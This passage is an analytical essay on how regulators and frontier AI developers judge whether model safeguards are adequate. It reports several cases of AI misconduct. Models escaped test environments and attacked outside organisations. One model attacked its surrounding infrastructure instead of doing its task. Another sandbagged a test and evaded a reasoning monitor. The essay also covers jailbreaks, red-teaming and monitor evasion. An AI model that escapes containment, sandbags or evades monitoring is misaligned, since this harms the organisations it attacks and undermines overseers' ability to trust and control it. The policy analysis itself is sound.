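The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the subjects included protection against theft of the model by humans or by AI, outside evaluators' access, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

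These are sensible questions about process and effectiveness. Virkkunen's public descriptions don't mention the level of risk that any company had declared acceptable.

Two sets of incidents sharpened the inquiry's focus. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

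In November the Commission asked for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about changed practices bears most directly on adequacy, because a company that has strengthened its safeguards has in effect conceded that it could have done more before.

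By 6 December the European Commission had announced no finding on whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's mitigations were adequate. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

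Any such case will start with an argument over whether the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as a test of the Act's reach. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both sets of incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but several lawyers doubt it.

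The Code addresses this more clearly than the Act. Its signatories promise to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to continue development only if the risk is acceptable. But the Commission has said that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. If the exemption covers these tests, OpenAI and Anthropic may have broken their commitments under the Code without breaking the law. That would leave a large gap in the law, because a model that can attack other companies from inside a laboratory can do harm without being on sale.

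In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as test results. The legal powers to do this now exist, so they are in effect asking for staff and the will to use those powers.

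### California and New York

American states examine developers' reasoning less closely but require more of it to be published. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply mitigations and review whether those mitigations are adequate before deployment. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

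SB 53 turns a developer's own promises into legal duties, but it doesn't require those promises to be good. Suppose one developer publishes a rule that it won't release a model that succeeds in at least half of its test attacks, while another writes that its leadership will "carefully consider" cyber risks. If both release models that succeed 55% of the time, only the first has clearly broken its framework. Vague commitments are therefore legally safer for developers. The law does penalise materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it constrains a developer that exaggerates its safeguards more than one that promises little.

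New York came close to setting an external criterion. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have found a developer's own risk limit too lax even if the developer had kept to it. The industry could fairly object that "unreasonable" is vague and that developers would learn its meaning only by being sued. But courts apply similar standards to doctors and engineers, and under an external standard, even a vague one, someone other than the developer decides what it means.

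Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended text, from bill A9449, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's model closely and leaves out the ban on unreasonable risk.

Schwab explains in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that the act requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations, but doesn't require them to commission an assessment. The act sets no qualifications for assessors and doesn't require anyone to send their results to the state. A developer could therefore comply whether it hired rigorous testers or a consultant who did only a cursory review. Schwab also argues that penalising departures from a company's own framework rewards companies for promising little, a weakness the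 act shares with California's law.

| | EU Code, backed by the AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Developer describes any use of it | Developer describes any use of it |
| Who sees the framework | AI Office in full; public in summary, if necessary | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
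| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must come from a single incident, such as one involving a weapon or a cyberattack, and amount to at least about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. If a model treated a million job applicants unfairly, that would not qualify, because each applicant would suffer a separate and much smaller harm. A developer can therefore comply fully with either law without writing anything about discrimination, whereas the EU Code would require it to at least consider the subject before setting it aside.

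### The federal government steps in

The US government has no general law on the safety of advanced models, but in June 2026 it overruled developers twice. Early that month, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any power to impose "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, considers this the order's most important clause. The same section provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has become dangerous, but the order does not require developers to pass it.

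Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an act of Congress. The Commerce Department instead used existing powers under export control law on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic was able to restore both models on 1 July.

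The administration intervened with OpenAI two weeks after it did with Anthropic. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations the government had vetted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the supposedly voluntary order had in practice set up an involuntary approval system. Lawfare's analysis also calls the result de facto licensing.

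In one respect, this is what critics of self-assessment ask for. A public authority with no revenue at stake judged the remaining risk too high, and the models came off the market within days. Neither the AI Office nor any state regulator has yet done anything comparable. National security officials may also know things about foreign hackers that Anthropic doesn't.

But nobody could check this judgement, because the government acted over security fears without publishing the test it had applied, the result it would have accepted or the safeguards that would have satisfied it. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called this an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. By contrast, outsiders could read Moonshot's rule for releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro and point out its flaws.

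Publishing a detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out would help attackers, and some of the evidence may be classified. This justifies withholding test questions, and perhaps scores, but it doesn't explain why developers and the public can't know in general terms what kind of danger leads to a withdrawal, who decides, or how a company can appeal.

The administration could have set out its criteria in the voluntary framework it reportedly finished in early August, but it declined to make the framework public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

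Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. Without a published standard, other developers can't tell whether new safeguards, further tests or negotiation ended the ban, so they can't design their own mitigations to meet whatever the government required.

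## How do companies decide that their safeguards are sufficient?

The US government did not publish its test for Anthropic's models, but the companies that build such models publish the tests they apply to their own work. The companies' tests appear in the safety frameworks that California's law and the EU Code call for, though the companies largely choose the tests themselves.

### What counts as enough

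OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, the promise also covers development.

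Before the decision, staff write a report on how severe harm could come about, which safeguards address each possibility, how well they work and what risk remains. They also choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it has to reach. This covers effectiveness fairly thoroughly, but whether the safeguards are adequate depends on what counts as "sufficiently" minimizing the risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance. Without one, a team could call the risk sufficiently minimized whether it was 70% or 99% sure that its filter would work.

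Anthropic used to list the controls that each future level of capability would require, but dropped the lists as too rigid. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks for "a strong argument" instead. One of its thresholds is a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. The developer of such a model should argue strongly that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the model.

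Anthropic recommends the strong argument to the whole industry and expects to meet that standard for this threshold, but doesn't guarantee it. It does commit to keeping its protections against such weapons at least as strong as they are now, and to explaining, for its decisions about models, whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. Anthropic judges its own arguments, but it concedes that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment and writes that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate.

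Google DeepMind and Meta also judge their own safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds, and an internal governance body decides whether that case is adequate. Meta's October 2026 framework, as Singhal reports, allows work to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Meta decides what is acceptable, though it holds workshops with outside specialists to identify possible catastrophes.

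| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, as a recommendation to the industry | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Evidence | A Risk Report every three to six months on capabilities, safeguards, remaining risk and benefits | Separate reports on the model's capabilities and its safeguards |
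| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group |
| Outside role | Review of the Risk Report, compulsory only in limited cases | Testing and expert opinions when OpenAI considers them warranted |
| Effect of competitors | Can help justify going ahead, with extra approval | Can justify weaker safeguards, under conditions |

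### Who can say no?

Both companies name a risk owner, which is better than leaving the role implicit. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate accepts any residual risk and decides whether to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms, however, and can decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

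At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether the risk assessment and any resulting plans are adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic also shares the full report with at least 200 employees, so an engineer who knows that a safeguard often fails can check whether the failures are included. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

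Anthropic has fairly strict rules for outside reviewers. They can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. They can publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information, but they can't stop a release. Anthropic has to commission a review only if both one of its models has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the Risk Report leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The trust can request a review in other cases.

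A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. It doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were good.

### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) described this as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This description is a fair warning about where the clause could lead, but it omits the conditions.

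Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 60% if it concluded that attackers would use the rival's model anyway. Two companies with this clause couldn't keep lowering their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But both could lower their safeguards in response to a third company that had made no such promise.

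Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, the factors it considers include the risk that other companies' models already pose. A separate clause on lowering safeguards requires OpenAI to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but these conditions don't apply to ordinary decisions. A rival with weak safeguards might therefore influence a release without OpenAI having to announce anything.

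Anthropic's specific promises about competitors mostly commit it to more caution. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make the strong argument. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their overall level of protection or delay. Neither promise covers the more likely case, in which some competitors are careful and others aren't. In that case, Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risk that others already create. It must still report the absolute risk, and if the comparison plays a major role, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

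This rule is better than Moonshot's rule for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which used only the comparison, but both rules can become looser as other companies become less careful.

### What the companies changed, and why

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was much firmer. It committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised from the beginning to pause if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place in time.

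Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is coherent, and a pause by one company could well achieve little. But it depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which Anthropic has an obvious interest in holding. The new version added regular Risk Reports, which require the company to explain more, but it weakened the company's promises about the level of risk it will accept.

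Earlier changes were more about measurement. The first policy required a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic removed the fixed buffer because the science of evaluation was too immature to support one, and doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Its own review of the first year, posted on its updates page (Anthropic, 2026), had found that one round of tests was three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and that those in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. A buffer that nobody can measure offers no protection, so there was a case for removing it, even though changing a rule after failing to meet it looks bad.

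In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It explained that, for weapons, the main danger was large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, which was more likely to happen through the product than through theft. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. The explanation may be right, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had given it well before a launch that depended on it.

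OpenAI's 2025 revision is harder to classify. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said it introduced "stronger requirements", while Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". That old limit applied to the risk after mitigation, which OpenAI measured by repeating its capability tests on the model with safeguards. The method is flawed, as OpenAI now acknowledges, because a model can refuse every question on a test and still answer the same question when someone words it cleverly. But the old rule did at least set a named limit on the remaining risk.

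The revision also removed persuasion, such as political manipulation, from the framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its usage rules and investigate misuse.

The EU Code brought part of the subject back by requiring measurable tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of what it does under the Code, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It has none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release. The full version for the AI Office may contain more, but the public summary doesn't specify a level of manipulation that would stop a release.

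### Scoring twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI compared twelve companies' frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria and gave a reason and a suggested improvement for each score.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

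Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, quantitative or qualitative. Most companies also avoided firm commitments on major decisions, for example by writing that they "may consider" a pause. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such documents are more useful to a company improving its own work than to outsiders who want to hold it to account.

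Governance had the widest gap between the median score (20%) and the best available practice (75%). The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. For analysing and evaluating risk, the best practices combined scored only 39%. Companies can improve their governance by copying one another and older industries, but none has yet committed to very good risk analysis.

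Stelling and colleagues acknowledge most of their study's limits. They scored documents, so a careful company with a vague policy could score lower than a careless one with a detailed policy. They checked whether commitments were present but did not assess their quality, and the scoring involved subjective judgement. The benchmark comes from industries with decades of accidents to learn from, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the companies' consistent failure to define a tolerable level of risk. The scores also predate the current policies of Anthropic and Meta.

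### The release of GPT-6 Astra

A company's conduct is easiest to follow when it releases a model and publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good example because it was the company's first model to reach a Critical threshold.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. One way to reach this level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security, began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

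OpenAI concluded from further tests that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts gave the model a goal and then only supervised it. After 29 hours, it had broken out of a web browser's protections, though in a version of the browser that lacked some normal defences. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found a way to gain greater control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. Tests by the outside firm Irregular had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

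Astra's safeguards had to deal with malicious users and with the model itself taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring add further protection. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding computer infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

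OpenAI used an automated search to find new ways around the safeguards, and some of them got Astra to help develop attacks. The company added fixes and was still testing those fixes against new variations when it wrote the system card.

Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that this was deliberate. A monitor that read only the models' written reasoning caught Sol almost every time but caught Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this covertly. This weakens the other evidence too, because capability tests could be misleading if a model can hide its abilities. However, OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall and saw this evasion mostly when it had told the model to evade.

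The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and did not directly test whether the model could evade a monitor.

On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released Astra two days later. The system card says that the leadership determined that "these safeguards are sufficient for Astra's public launch".

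As precautions, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. It also published some unfavorable results. But *Path to Astra* doesn't give a minimum acceptable refusal rate, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% was well above the minimum, barely above it, or whether there was no minimum at all. OpenAI withholds some of its more detailed internal report on safeguards because it could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the attack methods that worked, but a weaker reason to withhold a minimum refusal rate.

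It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept its 2025 promise that, for a Critical model, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Singhal's article of November 2026 still cites the 2025 version. OpenAI instead described its requirements for Astra in announcements, and in August it paused only the work that fell short of the new controls.

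The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes OpenAI treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. By that practice, its promise to halt would arguably have applied from 7 August. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet declared the model Critical in August, and that it had specified suitable safeguards by the time it did. The wording is too loose for an outsider to settle the matter.

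### A threshold that was hard to rule out

A company can also avoid deciding whether its safeguards are sufficient by deciding that a model hasn't reached the relevant threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. If it had, Anthropic's policy at the time would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

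Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, because the quality of the safeguards matters whether or not a model has crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced these rules.

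### Safe by whose standard?

For Singhal, such decisions establish security rather than safety, even when the company makes them carefully. Security here means enforcing a policy that its owner wrote, often around a single component. Safety concerns the whole system, including the model's users, and depends on what society will tolerate, as in Guide 51. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but whether people get shot depends on laws, training and the habits of gun owners. Similarly, a model could stay within every limit its developer set, and the risk to the public could still be intolerable.

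The contrast is overstated in one respect, because OpenAI's analysis of Astra did look beyond the model, for example at attackers who take over a trusted customer's account or split an attack into harmless-looking steps across several sessions. Singhal accepts that frameworks already assess how people will use a model and what harm remains, but objects that the developer who chose the risks and thresholds also makes the final judgment that its own mitigations are sufficient.

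That objection applies to Astra even if every test was accurate. OpenAI can measure how often the model refuses to help a hacker, but its conclusion that the remaining risk is low enough doesn't show that the hospitals or banks that might be attacked would accept that risk. The objection is a reason not to treat OpenAI's approval as society's. It doesn't suggest that Astra is especially dangerous, because Singhal makes no claim about how well the safeguards work.

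### "The science is still young"

The companies reply that they can't fix their thresholds in advance because the science changes too quickly, and they have good evidence for this. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, perhaps partly because some of the flaws were in its training data. OpenAI had to build a newer version of the test with recent flaws, and it retired two older hacking tests because they had become too easy. A company that had promised in 2024 to rely on those tests forever would now learn very little from them.

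But the youth of the science is mainly a reason to change the tests. A company could set a maximum yearly chance that its model contributes to an attack killing thousands of people, and keep that limit while it improved its methods. The estimates would be rough, and a bad one could make a dangerous model look acceptable. Still, as Stelling and colleagues point out, an explicit limit lets people see when a company weakens its standards. The youth of the science also doesn't explain missing risk officers and internal audits, which need no new discoveries. Anthropic's main reason for dropping its firmest promise in 2026 was competition, not the state of the science.

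Changing a definition can also change who gets to check the company. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research, which had proved difficult to apply. The threshold is no longer met if AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic argues, plausibly, that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration. But crossing it is one of the two conditions for compulsory outside review, so AI could now do much of Anthropic's research without the company having to commission a review.

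## What evidence can show that a technical safeguard works well enough?

Companies that build emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants also test their own products, but their criteria for "sufficient" are more definite than those of AI developers. In a typical system, a sensor detects rising pressure in a tank, and a controller responds by closing the inlet valve. Engineers call this kind of protection functional safety. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, sets numerical limits on how often the protection may fail.

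### Failure rates fixed in advance

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that has to act less than once a year, the level limits the chance that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or all the time, the level limits dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
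| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The required level depends on how much risk people will tolerate. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a function that has to act once a year and may fail 0.5% of the time, which is SIL 2. That means one failure every 200 years on average. If this is the tank's shutdown system, whoever chose the limit has accepted a rupture about that often. Someone willing to accept one every 50 years could allow a failure rate of 2%, and SIL 1 would be enough.

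IEC 61508 therefore still requires a value judgement. Lundteigen notes that authorities, companies or society define the acceptance criteria, depending on the sector. One part of the standard, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), illustrates several methods for getting from the criterion to a level, some with numbers and some without. The choice of method also depends on the sector and the circumstances.

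Once the level is fixed, though, a manufacturer has much less discretion. It can't describe a shutdown system that fails one time in 20 as SIL 2. A good failure rate isn't enough either, because the calculation can miss design mistakes. Each level also has requirements for how engineers design, program and check the system, and these get stricter as the level rises. Manufacturers usually have an outside company certify the result.

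The plant's owner then has to keep checking the failure rate. Staff record failures, recalculate the rate at regular intervals and compare it with the limit. If valves stick more often than the designers expected, the owner has to test them more frequently and consider replacing them. As long as staff record failures honestly, these checks will eventually reveal whether the design estimate was too optimistic.

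The standard also requires an assessor who is independent of the people doing the work. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) explains that independence must increase with the level, to guard against people confirming what they already believe. Intertek sells such assessments, so it has a reason to favour a strict reading. But the table of minimum requirements in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* also moves from an independent person to an independent department to an independent organisation.

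According to Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, an "independent organisation" can be part of the same company if it has the right skills and its management and resources are separate from the development team's. The engineering company ABB says that IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, doesn't tie independence to the level.

### What carries over to AI

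The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions, according to Lundteigen, because engineers are supposed to specify exactly what the software should do and understand it well enough to verify it. A filter that blocks questions about weapons learns from examples. Nobody can list in advance every question it should block, or read its code to find the ones it will miss. ISO and the IEC published a technical report in 2024 on possible ways to use AI in safety functions, and are developing it into a standard.

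Some of the method carries over. An AI developer can decide how much harm is tolerable before it designs a safeguard, work out how effective the safeguard has to be, and keep counting failures after release. It can also use more independent assessors when the possible harm is worse. SaferAI rated developers' safety frameworks and found that few developers take even the first step.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* states that there is "no agreed way to judge" whether these safeguards are effective. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine results from different tests to indicate which kinds of attacker a set of safeguards can stop. Developers would report results separately for each way they offer a model, because the same model may have a strict filter in one product and a looser one in another. They would also report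 how often the safeguards block harmless questions, so that a filter couldn't get a good score by blocking nearly everything.

These levels would resemble SILs, but assigning them would require a reliable way to measure how often an AI safeguard fails.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

If testers send a chatbot 3,000 dangerous requests and its filter blocks every one, the filter could still have a failure rate above zero. If it let through 1 request in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 blocks in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make this result even less likely, so statisticians put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000. For any large test without failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

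For a shutdown valve that has to act once a year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be at the strict end of SIL 2. But if users send a popular chatbot ten million risky requests, the same rate means 10,000 failures. The real number could be much lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 10,000. To lower that bound to ten failures, the testers would need three million trials without a failure.

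Whether 10,000 failures are too many depends on what gets through the filter. A company might reasonably accept that many if the filter is meant to stop rude jokes, but could hardly accept them if each one gave someone a usable step towards a biological weapon.

Even the figure of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the trials are independent and resemble what real users will send. If the testers wrote 30 questions and reworded each 100 times, they may have learned little more than they would have from 30 trials, and 30 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 10%.

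*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests of dangerous abilities show only the least a model can do, because users may find better methods than the testers did. Developers therefore know that their safeguards must cover more than the abilities they have seen, but not how much more. The model may also behave differently outside the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that test results before release don't reliably predict risk afterwards.

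### People who adapt

Unlike a valve, a safeguard against misuse faces people who are trying to defeat it. Someone who wants weapons instructions can reword a request after every refusal. Even if each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a person who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from refusals and from each other.

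Their successes aren't independent, either. A wording that works once often works again, and some methods, called universal jailbreaks, work for almost any request. If someone posts one online, the failure rate among people who copy it can jump from less than 1 in 1,000 to nearly 100%, even though the model and filter haven't changed. The 3,000 clean tests may have been accurate for the requests the testers thought of, but the developer can't use them to predict how soon somebody will think of something else.

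A second filter may add less protection than a simple calculation suggests. If two filters each miss 1 attack in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both. But an attack that gets past one may well get past the other, especially if the company trained both on the same examples. Functional safety engineers call this a common cause failure. An assessor might check whether the backup parts of a shutdown system depend on the same circuit card. AI developers have a harder job because no wiring diagram shows what two filters have in common. Layers still help, as Bengio and colleagues find, but a developer can't work out the combined failure rate just by multiplying the individual rates.

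### Measuring effort instead

Against people who adapt, it is more useful to know how much work it takes to defeat a safeguard than how often it fails on a fixed list of requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends a process in which such measurements can serve as evidence. The developer should:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally including which attackers it has in mind.
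2. List the safeguards, including limits on who gets access and measures that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with third parties either collecting or reviewing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will develop new attacks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

Many companies have a usage policy that forbids cyberattacks. In the first step, the institute wants the developer to turn this rule for users into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks. Testers can then show that a developer hasn't met the requirement. In the last step, the developer decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The institute sees value in letting outsiders criticise the developer's justification and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

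In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the institute, apply these steps to a hypothetical AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Their safety case has to support one claim, that the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from a certain kind of misuse above a threshold, T, which the developer could express in deaths per year or in financial damage.

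#### The red team

Specialists first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, people the developer pays to attack its safeguards, then tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer grades each answer on a scale from useless to as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards. For each attacker, it also plots a curve of the total number of requests answered against hours spent.

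Some safeguards, such as account bans, need to be assessed separately. If the developer banned red team members whenever they aroused suspicion, the team would spend much of its time opening new accounts and less of it looking for weaknesses. In the example, members keep their accounts, and each ban they would have received adds hours to their recorded time. A second team works out how many hours to add by trying to get around the identity checks.

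Much of the design aims to motivate the red team, because a team that made little effort would make any safeguard look good. Contractors receive a bonus for getting past the safeguard, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. Nobody on the team should own shares in the company. Members may use the internet, other AI models and methods sold on black markets, since real attackers can do the same. These precautions are sensible and address the conflict of interest more directly than most of the guidance that developers follow.

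#### From effort to harm

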